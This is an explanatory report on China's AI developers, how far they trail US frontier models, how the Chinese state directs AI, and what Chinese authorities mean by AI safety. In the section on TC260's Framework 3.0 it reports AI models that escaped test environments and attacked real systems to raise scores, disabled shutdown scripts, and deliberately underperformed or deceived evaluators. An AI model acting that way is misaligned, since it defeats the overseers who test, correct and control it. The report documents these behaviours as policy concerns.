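# What China's AI Development Means for AI Safety and Governance

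## What does a reader need to know about China's AI sector?

China is the second country, after the United States, whose companies build AI models close to the highest level of capability. Its government has its own plans for the technology and its own view of the dangers. This matters to safety everywhere because a model made in China can do harm in other countries, and because governments and companies elsewhere decide how cautious to be based partly on how close Chinese models are to the most capable ones.

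### Some terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. In 2026 most of these come from American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, which determine its output. The American frontier developers mostly keep their weights private and sell access through an app or a programming interface (API), so they can watch for abuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. A model has open weights when its developer publishes them. Anyone with the hardware can then run and alter the model, and nobody can recall the copies. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) notes that many people reserve "open source" for the uncommon releases that also include the training data and code.

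Safeguards are the training and filters meant to make a model refuse or block harmful uses. Model evaluation means testing what a model can do and whether its safeguards work. Much of this testing relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks.

CBRN misuse is the use of AI to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A person intends the harm, and the model supplies knowledge or skill that the person lacks. Loss of control means an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in a way they cannot stop or reverse. This can happen without anyone intending harm.

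### The developers

DeepSeek, a startup in Hangzhou, became famous in January 2025, when its low-cost R1 model came close to the best American systems. It publishes the weights of its main models, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that it would probably keep doing so for its most advanced ones, according to Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. The company's stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI). Liang expects that getting there will involve a model that can research and develop its own next version, according to 李 and 温 (2026), *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, in the Chinese business paper National Business Daily. DeepSeek long refused outside capital, but in May it raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion). The investors included the internet company Tencent and China's national AI industry fund, according to EFE's *Fundador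 de DeepSeek señala al acceso a computación como la mayor brecha*. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of observations from the World AI Conference in Shanghai by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), now describes DeepSeek as partly state-owned.

Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, has published the weights of most of its Qwen models but sells some of the strongest versions only through an API. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), a study for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, gives Qwen 3 Max as the example and mentions a dispute between engineers who wanted full release and managers who cared more about API revenue. After the summer's other Chinese releases, NDTV reported a plan to publish the weights of the newer Qwen3.8 Max too. Outside developers have built more than 100,000 derivative models on Qwen.

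Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models. It released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and put the full weights online eleven days later. Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing and makes the GLM models. According to the list of releases in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, Zhipu has published weights since 2022. However, it kept its flagship model closed in 2024 and reversed that policy only after DeepSeek's success with R1.

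ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is the exception among the large developers because it keeps its Doubao models closed, though Meinhardt and colleagues count it among the companies that have also worked on open ones. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, its chatbot has about 380 million monthly users, less than half the number ChatGPT reaches in a week. Xiaomi, which makes phones and electric cars, started working on language models late and publishes the weights of its MiMo series.

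Tencent, Baidu, MiniMax, StepFun and others trail these six, but the field is shrinking. Graylin saw far fewer models at the Shanghai conference in July 2026 than the hundred or more shown the year before.

### How far behind the frontier

Tests from 2026 mostly put the best Chinese models about four to eight months behind the best American ones. The size of this gap matters politically, so it helps to know what each estimate measures. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, argued that every month counts because the American lead is "only six to nine months". 80,000 Hours, which favours slowing AI down, quotes him to dispute that conclusion.

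The four-month figure comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI capabilities. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) compared open models with closed ones regardless of nationality, though the top open model in Epoch's table that spring, Kimi K2.6, was Chinese. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open model then available and found the latest date on which the best model overall, open or closed, was not significantly better. The lag for that day is the time since that date, and the average lag over all the days is four months.

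The test is lenient, since an open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of random resamplings of the benchmark scores. When Edwards and Emberson required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months. In Epoch's separate comparison by country, Chinese models have trailed the US frontier by a similar amount, about seven months on average. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses the seven-month figure as its baseline.

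The choice of benchmarks matters at least as much. In its technical paper on V4, the model it released in April 2026, DeepSeek put itself about three to six months behind the frontier, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models, put the same model about eight months behind. It used nine benchmarks in five fields, including two held-out benchmarks whose questions developers could not have trained on. A comparison on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models*, found more generally that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. But private tests can also overstate the gap, because the people who run them often reach open models through outside hosting companies, and a poorly hosted model scores below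 its real ability.

Comparing models by release date also makes China look closer to the United States than it is. Epoch can only score publicly available models, and American companies sometimes hold back their strongest models for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead to account for this, based on one writer's estimate rather than a measurement.

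The British AI Security Institute (AISI), CAISI's counterpart, looked only at cyber capability. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the lag at four to seven months, depending on the kind of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or reverse-engineering a program, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best American models released four months before it. On a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months AISI measured through most of 2025. But the models GLM-5.2 matched came out before April 2026, when two American systems, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI has recorded. AISI warned that its result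 did not predict whether open models would make similar jumps.

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (17 July 2026) based its claim mainly on a leaderboard where users vote for the answer they prefer. The Chinese model Kimi K3 had finished there ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June. Six days later, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint test of Kimi K3 on cyber tasks. The model reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. On a set of 41 known browser vulnerabilities, it never managed to run its own code on the target, while the strongest American models did so in about 20 cases. The leaderboard and the cyber test can both be right, because votes record which answer people like, many models near the top of such a ranking are hard to tell apart, and a long attack can show differences that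 don't appear in a chat.

Gaps given as percentages also need careful reading. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run China Daily, put the gap in October at around 3%, the lowest on record. That figure is a difference in scores, and even a small one can represent a lot of time. On Epoch's index, for instance, GPT-5.5 scores only about 5% higher than GPT-5, though it was released more than eight months later.

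The longest estimates of China's lag come from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and they are also the least settled. He spoke privately to investors for almost four hours in May 2026, and a transcript spread online in July. 李 and 温 obtained a copy, which an institution that had invested in DeepSeek confirmed; DeepSeek did not reply to them. The published accounts differ. According to Cheung and Wang, who worked from a copy posted online, Liang said that China has 5% of US computing power and is therefore two years behind. EFE, citing the Chinese outlet Yicai, reports that he placed DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind the leading American firms, with comparable results from about one-twentieth of their computing power. *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) gives six to 18 months for the Chinese industry as a whole. Five percent is one-twentieth, so these are probably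 versions of one remark, but it is unclear whether Liang was comparing two countries or his own company with its rivals. In either case, he was giving a founder's judgement about resources to people whose money would help pay for more of them, not reporting a test result.

Chinese developers can be further behind in compute than in model performance. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank whose work ChinaTalk summarises, estimates that the top US labs have about 16 times the compute of their Chinese counterparts, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with compute in the past, that gap alone should give the US labs a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, reduces that lead by about 6.5 months, though the evidence for this is scarce. On this reading,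 the longer estimates of China's lag reflect compute alone, while the shorter ones include what Chinese developers gain by learning from American models.

The gap may now be growing. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a lag of six to seven months on cyber tasks, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so this does not prove a change since July. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, an article in the trade publication Tom's Hardware, projected that the lag could reach nine months because Chinese developers were losing access to rented chips and American companies were making distillation harder. The same article reported that Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 points on the Artificial Analysis index, a composite of benchmarks, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. A recent change to the index's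 method had put Chinese models somewhat further behind.

### Money, chips and people

In 2025 the four biggest American technology companies put $350 billion or more into AI, and the comparable Chinese companies less than $40 billion between them. Cheung and Wang take both figures from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body of the US Congress. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn.

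There is no comparably firm figure for compute. Liang's 5% and the Institute for Progress's factor of 16 (about 6%) are close, but the institute compares leading labs, so its number should not be read as the ratio between the two countries. China clearly has less compute than the United States. US export controls keep the best chips out of China, and Liang told his investors that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia, the American market leader. In Shanghai in July, practitioners told Graylin that Huawei's chips were roughly two generations behind, and he concluded that Chinese companies still trained their frontier models largely on foreign hardware, which they accessed through partners abroad.

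China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that this helps only a little, because power cannot replace missing chips. She also gives little weight to claims that Chinese talent is returning home. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025, and DeepSeek had one-twentieth as many employees as Anthropic at the end of that year. The retention figure covers only people who had already left China, though. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and 80,000 Hours reports that a growing number of them stay there to work.

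### The state bodies

Most of these developers are private companies, but they answer to several public bodies whose names recur:

- The State Council is China's cabinet and issues the national plans for AI.
- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the economic planning agency.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the lead regulator of online services and generative AI.
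- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) is the industry ministry.
- The Ministry of Commerce handles export controls, and in 2026 it called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models.
- TC260 is the national standards committee for cybersecurity and writes most AI safety standards.
- CAICT is a research academy under MIIT that tests models and advises on policy.
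- CnAISDA is a network of Chinese institutions that represents China abroad as its counterpart to an AI safety institute.

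## How far does the Chinese state direct AI development?

The Chinese government sets national AI targets, supplies part of the money and decides which AI services may open to the public, while companies mostly decide which models to build and how. In *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Remler (2026) gives this division little weight because in China "any company can function as an instrument of state power". Charles Sun, a fellow at Yale, disagrees in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a Stanford collection of expert comments on China's latest five-year plan. He argues that officials change costs and incentives until following national priorities is also good business, rather than telling firms which models to build or which chips to use. Both may be right, since Remler is describing what the state could do and Sun is describing what it usually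 does.

### National plans

The 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan set ambitious targets and named national champions. According to Remler, it also steered state resources toward particular capabilities and required military and civilian researchers to share their results.

The "AI+" plan, which the State Council (2025) published in August, is mostly about using AI. It covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. It aims for the "penetration rate" of smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The plan doesn't specify what these are percentages of. Its list of devices includes phones, cars, home appliances and wearables, so ordinary consumer purchases could bring China much closer to these targets.

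The State Council addressed the plan to ministries and provincial governments, which are supposed to turn it into their own programmes. The manufacturing version, translated by CSET as *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, calls for selecting 1,000 benchmark enterprises. Graylin and colleagues report that regional leaders' careers depend on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation and social stability. Spreading AI through local industry can help with several of these, and none of them requires the world's most capable model.

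The 15th Five-Year Plan, adopted in March 2026 and running to 2030, mentions AI 52 times, compared with six in the previous plan, by Martin Chorzempa's count for DigiChina. But Ben Murphy, who manages translations of Chinese policy at Georgetown University, notes that leading firms are also to get more freedom over technical approach, partners and spending, even on state-funded projects. Planners worry that Chinese discoveries come disproportionately from state universities and institutes, and that companies then fail to use them. A national plan can therefore start programmes and direct officials and money to a field, but it has little direct control over research inside a private lab.

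### Money, computing power and procurement

In March 2026 major Chinese banks began to lend more to technology firms, and some aimed to increase loans to innovative companies by around 30%, Paul Triolo writes in the DigiChina forum. Local governments offer startups office space, limited computing resources and access to city and provincial leaders. Founders often value this access most. Central and local governments ask for shares in return. According to Graylin and colleagues, firms that plan to expand abroad often resist, because a state shareholder can be a liability in foreign markets.

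The state can easily start computing projects, but steering them can be hard. Local governments raced to build data centres to meet regional targets, often without checking whether the grid could supply them or whether anyone needed them. The new plan gives the central government back more authority over where data centres are built and calls for a national network that sends work to underused ones. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a consultancy, told DigiChina that state intervention can help most here, since the state can do little more to speed up the engineering of advanced chips.

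Procurement affects companies' choice of hardware. The Ministry of Finance has proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic products when public bodies compare bids. Subsidies have reportedly cut electricity costs by up to half for some data centres that run on Chinese processors. According to Sun, Zhipu adapted its GLM models to Huawei and Cambricon chips before the five-year plan was final because large public contracts had come to require this in practice. A company that earns its money from private or foreign customers has less reason to use Chinese chips.

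### Permission, law and the party

A developer must register a public AI service with the Cyberspace Administration of China and pass a security assessment before launch. This lets officials block a product, but it gives them much less control over a model that a lab is still training or using internally.

Regulators can also step in after a launch. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, described the usual pattern to DigiChina as "trigger-based regulation", a term from the five-year plan. Regulators let a new technology grow, tolerate the uncertainty and intervene quickly once a problem becomes serious and politically visible. The shift from tolerance to intervention can be abrupt, as it was in the earlier crackdown on China's internet companies, which frightened investors and founders.

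The party's power over firms goes beyond regulation. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to assist intelligence work, and Remler argues that no Chinese company has the legal basis or political freedom to refuse a party request. This shows what officials could demand of an AI lab, but not how often they have made such demands or whether they have used them to set its research agenda.

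Lab leaders' statements suggest a looser relationship. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, they told Graylin that the government was not pressuring them to stop publishing weights and that Alibaba had closed some models for business reasons. They may have been guarded with a foreign visitor. That same month, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Beijing was considering export restrictions on advanced models. Graylin and colleagues suggest that the labs may not have known about this, that officials may have disagreed among themselves, or that the restriction may have been narrower than a general move to closed weights. None of these explanations is consistent with labs taking regular orders from Beijing.

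### Chips, people and foreign ties

The state has intervened more forcefully in the chip trade. Trivium China's *Regulating open source* (2026) describes a hard line on imports of Nvidia chips. It also reports that in July regulators were discussing how to stop foreign manufacturers from producing chips designed by Huawei, Alibaba or ByteDance. Such measures create demand for Chinese chipmakers but hold back the labs, because domestic chips are weaker. The import restrictions have gaps, however. DeepSeek increased its fundraising target in the autumn partly because high-end Nvidia chips had become more expensive, which suggests it could still get them.

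The state influences AI talent mainly through education. The AI+ plan calls for changes to university majors and new ways to train leading researchers, and it encourages companies to use shares and stock options to retain those researchers. The education changes take years to produce researchers, and companies still decide whom to hire.

The government can also limit where a company raises money. Graylin found that Beijing was reluctant to let its leading firms list on foreign exchanges, which leaves founders and investors with fewer ways to sell their shares.

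### DeepSeek

DeepSeek is a good test of the state-led account because it began with almost no help from the state and is now taking a lot of public money. R1 was a private project because Liang founded DeepSeek in 2023, funded it through his own investment business and controlled 89.5% of it before the first outside investors came in, according to Exame's *Fundo estatal da China quer liderar rodada que deve avaliar DeepSeek* (2026).

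*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that Liang met Premier Li Qiang and President Xi Jinping within weeks of the release. Over the following year, DeepSeek helped Huawei and other Chinese chip companies make their products better at running powerful models. This work served Beijing's goal of self-sufficiency, but DeepSeek also had its own reason to do it because it had trouble getting foreign chips. It isn't clear that officials had to ask for the help.

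When Liang finally looked for investors, a state fund hoped to lead the round. Exame identified it as the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, which had backed chipmakers but had not publicly backed a language-model lab. Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise* says the National AI Industry Investment Fund had considered leading. Neither fund ended up leading the round. Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang himself put in about 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan raised, and that the AI fund contributed about one billion.

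Liang also set unusual terms. Most investors had to put their money into a partnership that he manages, leave it there for five years and give up voting rights. Only the state AI fund was exempt. It bought shares directly, kept its votes and could sell when it liked, according to The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*, which relays a Reuters report whose details Reuters could not fully verify. Still, the fund's one billion yuan, in a company valued at about 400 billion, buys roughly a quarter of one percent of the votes.

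DeepSeek's second funding round, in October 2026, raised 105.5 billion yuan (about $15.8 billion). State-owned investors supplied about 27% of it, up from 2% in the first round, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which summarises reporting by the American publication The Information. They included China Mobile, China Telecom and the insurer China Life. Company records published in November confirm several of these names. 郑's *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (2026) reports that the new investors again have no votes. Their money went into a holding partnership that owns 17.3% of DeepSeek. If stakes in the partnership are proportional to investment, the state-owned investors in this round hold a little under 5% of the company.

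DeepSeek is partly state-owned, but the state's stake is small and nearly all of it is silent. The state can influence the company in other ways. Graylin and colleagues think DeepSeek's valuation depends on its standing as a national champion and on expected long-term state support. A founder who needs that support has a reason to listen to the state, regardless of the shareholder agreement. DeepSeek has also hired a state-backed broker, CITIC Securities, to prepare for a possible listing in Shanghai, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race* (2026). A listing would subject it to oversight by another regulator.

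There is no sign so far that the new money has changed Liang's research aims. One of Jiang's sources said Liang told investors in May that DeepSeek would do anything that makes models more intelligent and had no interest in anything else. According to Mint, the pressure to change came from investors who wanted the company to charge for more of its products. DeepSeek has been expanding its teams for AI agents, which could bring in revenue.

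### Is Beijing racing to AGI?

Liang wants AGI. Whether the government does too is a separate question, and analysts disagree about it.

One side argues that Beijing mainly wants to spread AI through the economy and end China's dependence on foreign technology. The AI+ targets measure adoption, not capability, and the South China Morning Post noted that the AI+ plan stops short of pursuing AGI. In the DigiChina forum, Johanna Costigan makes the same case about the March 2026 documents. The government's annual work report left out AGI. The five-year plan only encourages exploring paths toward it, which suggests to her that officials see it as a longer-term possibility. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* also concludes that the plan prioritizes broad deployment over an exclusive focus on the frontier.

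Costigan adds that the Chinese term in the plan, 通用人工智能, literally means "general-purpose AI", so it may refer to a tool with many uses rather than a machine with human-like intelligence. This part of her argument is weaker, because Xinhua, the state news agency, translated the same passage as "artificial general intelligence" in *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). Graylin found that Chinese labs tend to define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work". That is less ambitious than some American definitions, but a system that met it would still be very powerful.

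On the other side, the 15th Five-Year Plan does include AGI as a goal. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls it the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that the plan also promises "extraordinary measures" in AI and other frontier technologies. The plan raises the possibility of very large computing clusters. Since October, state-owned companies have had billions of yuan invested in a lab whose founder says he cares only about making models more intelligent.

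China's chip policy seems to me the best evidence of Beijing's priorities, because it requires a sacrifice. A government in a sprint to AGI would want its labs to have every Nvidia chip they could get, but Beijing has restricted imports to help its own chipmakers. Trivium China reads this, together with a willingness to slow model releases, as a choice of long-term development over a race for the most advanced model. But a country preparing for a longer race to AGI would also seek self-sufficiency, especially if it expected the United States to keep cutting off its supplies. The chip policy is therefore evidence against a sprint, but not against AGI as an eventual goal.

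The amount of state funding also doesn't suggest a crash programme. The state's share of DeepSeek's second funding round is about $4 billion, which is a lot for a startup but little more than 1% of what the four largest US technology companies spent on AI in 2025. This figure doesn't cover all state support, which reaches the labs in other forms too.

Military-civil fusion, a national priority since 2017, complicates the argument. The policy aims to remove barriers between civilian innovation and military use so that the People's Liberation Army can benefit from commercial advances. According to the defence publisher Janes, the new five-year plan gives priority to "intelligentised" warfare, Chinese strategists' term for warfare that relies on AI and unmanned systems. If the army can draw on whatever private labs produce, the spread of AI through the economy also strengthens the army, so an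 emphasis on diffusion will do little to reassure foreign defence ministries.

However, this doesn't show that Beijing is racing to AGI, because fusion is about who can use a technology once it exists and would apply just as much to drones or logistics models. Even Remler, who stresses the military danger, says that practical friction slows adoption. The public record fits a government that puts diffusion and self-sufficiency first and lets private companies pursue AGI with growing amounts of state money. Those priorities could change before the next five-year plan, particularly if officials came to believe that an American company was close to AGI.

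### What strong levers could mean for safety

People draw two opposite conclusions about safety from the Chinese state's power. The hopeful one is that Beijing could stop a dangerous project quickly. It can refuse a launch, call in executives, restrict chips or withdraw support without waiting for a new law. Its earlier crackdown on internet companies showed that it will accept large losses when it decides something matters.

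But officials can only stop a project they know about. Registration happens at launch, and by then a lab may have been using a dangerous model internally for months. Waiting for a visible problem before regulating, as Zhang describes, works well enough when the first accident is small, but not if the first problem is a model that has already escaped control or one whose weights thousands of people have downloaded.

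The same power could also be used to hide an accident or push a lab to go faster. A local leader whose career depends on growth and stability has good reasons to keep quiet about a failure at the city's most famous company. Remler describes a party that tolerates no independent centres of power. In such a system, an engineer whose superiors don't want to hear about a problem has few other places to report it. Pressure to move fast could also come from the central government, and Chorzempa notes that the five-year plan repeatedly calls on officials to "accelerate" AI. These arguments are based on incentives, not on a known case of officials covering up an AI accident.

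The DeepSeek case suggests that for years the state did not pay close attention to what happened inside the leading labs, although both conclusions depend on it doing so.

The most useful evidence that state direction helps safety would be a case in which Chinese regulators delayed a strong model because of a test for CBRN misuse or loss of control, with no political content involved. The evidence would be better still if the developer kept its public contracts and state investors afterwards, because other labs would learn that they can admit a problem and stay in business. It would also help to know whether regulators can inspect models before release, and whether incident reports go straight to a national body or first pass through local officials who have an interest in the company. The warning signs would be punishment for an engineer who reported a failure, or a lab that dropped its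 safety tests to meet an official deadline. At DeepSeek, it matters whether state investors gain votes and what they then ask Liang to do.

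## What do Chinese authorities mean by AI safety?

Chinese officials will use their power over AI companies to prevent a catastrophe only if they see that as part of their job. Since 2024 they have increasingly said that it is. But the Chinese term for AI safety also covers much that is unrelated to catastrophes, and the binding rules so far have mainly concerned political content.

### One word for safety and security

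The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" (protection against accidents) and "security" (protection against attackers). It forms part of the terms for food safety, cybersecurity and national security. Concordia AI, a Beijing group that promotes international cooperation on AI safety, includes both meanings when its newsletter *AI Safety in China #20* translates a well-known official slogan: technology should be "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable".

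The party counts its own hold on power as part of national security, so *anquan* also covers social stability and what a chatbot may say about Taiwan. Because the term is so broad, researchers who worry about loss of control can work under a heading that officials already support. It also lets officials present censorship to foreign audiences as ordinary safety work.

Some of the risks that Chinese authorities list would worry any regulator. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes a model that exploited flaws in its test environment, escaped, and broke into a real external system to improve its test score. TC260 names no company, but the description fits the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, by escaped OpenAI agents.

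Beijing's definition of AI safety covers political risks that other definitions don't, such as questions about Uyghur culture. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and propaganda, examined a Chinese standard from March 2025 that lists 31 main risks in generative AI. Violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, come first. One set of sample test questions, partly written by a body that helped draft the standard, puts efforts to preserve Uyghur culture under that heading. China Media Project then asked three Chinese models to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Alibaba's model suggested some and praised the government's work. The models from DeepSeek and Zhipu gave evasive answers that would count as safe under the sample questions, naming no programmes and saying that the government was working hard to preserve every ethnic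 group's traditions.

Framework 3.0 also lists foreign export controls as a safety risk, because they could cut off chips, software and services. Many governments worry about depending on foreign chips, but TC260 places the problem among the risks inherent in AI, in the same chapter as unreliable models. An appendix on trustworthy AI includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides, according to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a commentary on the Korean news site OhmyNews.

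### The safety framework from 2024 to 2026

TC260 has published a version of its framework every September since 2024, under the guidance of the CAC. The framework isn't binding, but TC260 develops standards to carry it out. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, notes that TC260 drafted a list of the standards needed for version 1.0 within four months of its release. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October 2025. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the yearly updates let the CAC keep its influence without rushing out new binding law.

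Sheehan and Singer think the framework's main audience is domestic, although TC260 also publishes it in English, which could mean it is mainly for show abroad. They point out that the CAC released version 2.0 during China's Cybersecurity Week, not at the UN meetings a week later. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that version 3.0 also came out during Cybersecurity Week, on 14 September 2026. That was shortly before Xi met Trump, so this time the date suited both domestic and foreign audiences.

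**Version 1.0 (2024)** treated loss of control as a future possibility. TC260 wrote that it could not rule out future AI obtaining outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware, seeking power and competing with humans for control, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, which draws on Reuters reporting.

Version 2.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework (2025) added the possibility that a sudden leap in intelligence could precede a loss of control. It made preventing loss of control a governing principle and proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that it had brought existential risks into policy considerations. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the framework also introduced five levels of risk, the highest being "extremely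 serious".

Version 2.0 also went further on weapons. TC260 warned that terrorists could learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons through AI systems that retrieve information from outside sources. It proposed keeping sensitive material out of the training data. That might make a model less knowledgeable, but it would do little about this danger, because such a system can retrieve material it was never trained on.

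Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. TC260 was concerned that a defect in one published model would spread to all the models built on it, and that criminals would find it easier to train malicious models. It proposed only to strengthen the assessment of how flaws spread.

**Version 3.0 (2026)** treats part of the loss-of-control problem as a current problem, no longer a future one. TC260 cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, or deliberately performed worse when they recognised a test. It now lists deceiving evaluators and hiding abilities among ordinary model failures. It also sees signs that AI is beginning to improve itself recursively, and asks whether humans could lose control of the technology's speed and direction. A new appendix on AI agents calls for giving each agent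 its own identity and as few permissions as possible, and for requiring human approval of high-risk operations.

Version 3.0 is more precise about open weights than its predecessor. TC260 now says that users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards and that the developer cannot fix every copy. It also criticizes closed models, because one company designs their safeguards and outsiders can hardly check them. The comparison is convenient for China, although both criticisms are fair.

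Biology is less prominent in version 3.0's additions. OhmyNews reports that the new version includes all the catastrophic risks that concern American policymakers, and TC260 now wants research into common rules for dealing with such risks. The same opening passage calls promoting innovation the "first priority" (第一要务).

### How much priority catastrophic risks get

In November 2025, CAICT, the industry ministry's research academy, published a report that prioritized AI risks by their severity, their likelihood and the maturity of the technology behind them, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. CAICT judged that loss of control over AGI would be extremely severe but was unlikely in the near term, and that the technology was immature, so it gave the risk "medium-low priority". It gave data leaks from customer-service chatbots a higher rating, medium priority.

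That ranking is defensible for a regulator deciding what to do this year, but it is a poor way to prepare for a disaster that might come with little warning, because the risk remains a low priority until it is close. CAICT did call for long-term monitoring and technical preparation. Its estimate of likelihood has also become harder to defend, because ten months later TC260 described models that resisted shutdown and broke out of tests, though those incidents fall far short of an AI that nobody can stop.

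CAICT's report didn't discuss CBRN misuse, although the academy's president, Yu Xiaohui, had spoken publicly about its importance. Three days later, the State Council's information office published a white paper on arms control that called the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals (those with both civilian and weapons uses) "increasingly prominent". Concordia AI believes this was the first policy document directly from the central government to highlight that danger. The white paper's sections on nuclear and biological weapons don't mention AI. It may have singled out chemicals because China had recently co-hosted a workshop on AI and chemical safety with the international chemical weapons watchdog, rather than because officials consider them a greater danger.

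The CAC's warnings became more specific in 2026. In May, it joined the economic planning agency and the industry ministry in naming "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems. The CAC had also flagged biological risks from AI, according to the headline of Concordia AI's 10 September newsletter.

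*Anquan* covers both concern about AI acting on its own and the familiar fear of a foreign power with better weapons. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, expressed that fear that month when he wrote that advanced American models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure.

Xi Jinping attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in person for the first time on 17 July 2026 (Vaid, 2026, *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*). Safety and governance were prominent in his speech, according to the Shanghai news site Sixth Tone. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reports that he said developing and governing AI should be a global effort, but also repeated China's objection to the "overstretching" of national security (*guojia anquan*). Xi was objecting to other countries' broad use of the concept,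 but his own government also stretches it to cover questions about Uyghur culture.

His presence showed that the top leadership was paying attention to AI governance, but not that he ranks loss of control any higher than CAICT did. In September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was more direct about the danger. Asked about warnings from American AI researchers, he said that countries should strengthen safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

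### Who argues for these concerns

The most prominent advocates are a fairly small group of scientists and former officials, many at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua is China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. He told the Shanghai conference in 2024 that AI was like a new species far more powerful than humans and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xue Lan, also at Tsinghua, advises the State Council. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the 2023 international statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Chinese academics often bring policy ideas into government, so these people have more influence than their job titles suggest.

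They also wanted an AI safety institution, an idea Singer and colleagues trace to the November 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, where China was a guest and the British and American governments announced the first AI safety institutes. Over the following year, several Chinese groups competed to become the counterpart, and some put up websites presenting themselves as China's institute. The government didn't choose between them, and in February 2025 leading institutions jointly launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) on the sidelines of the Paris AI summit.

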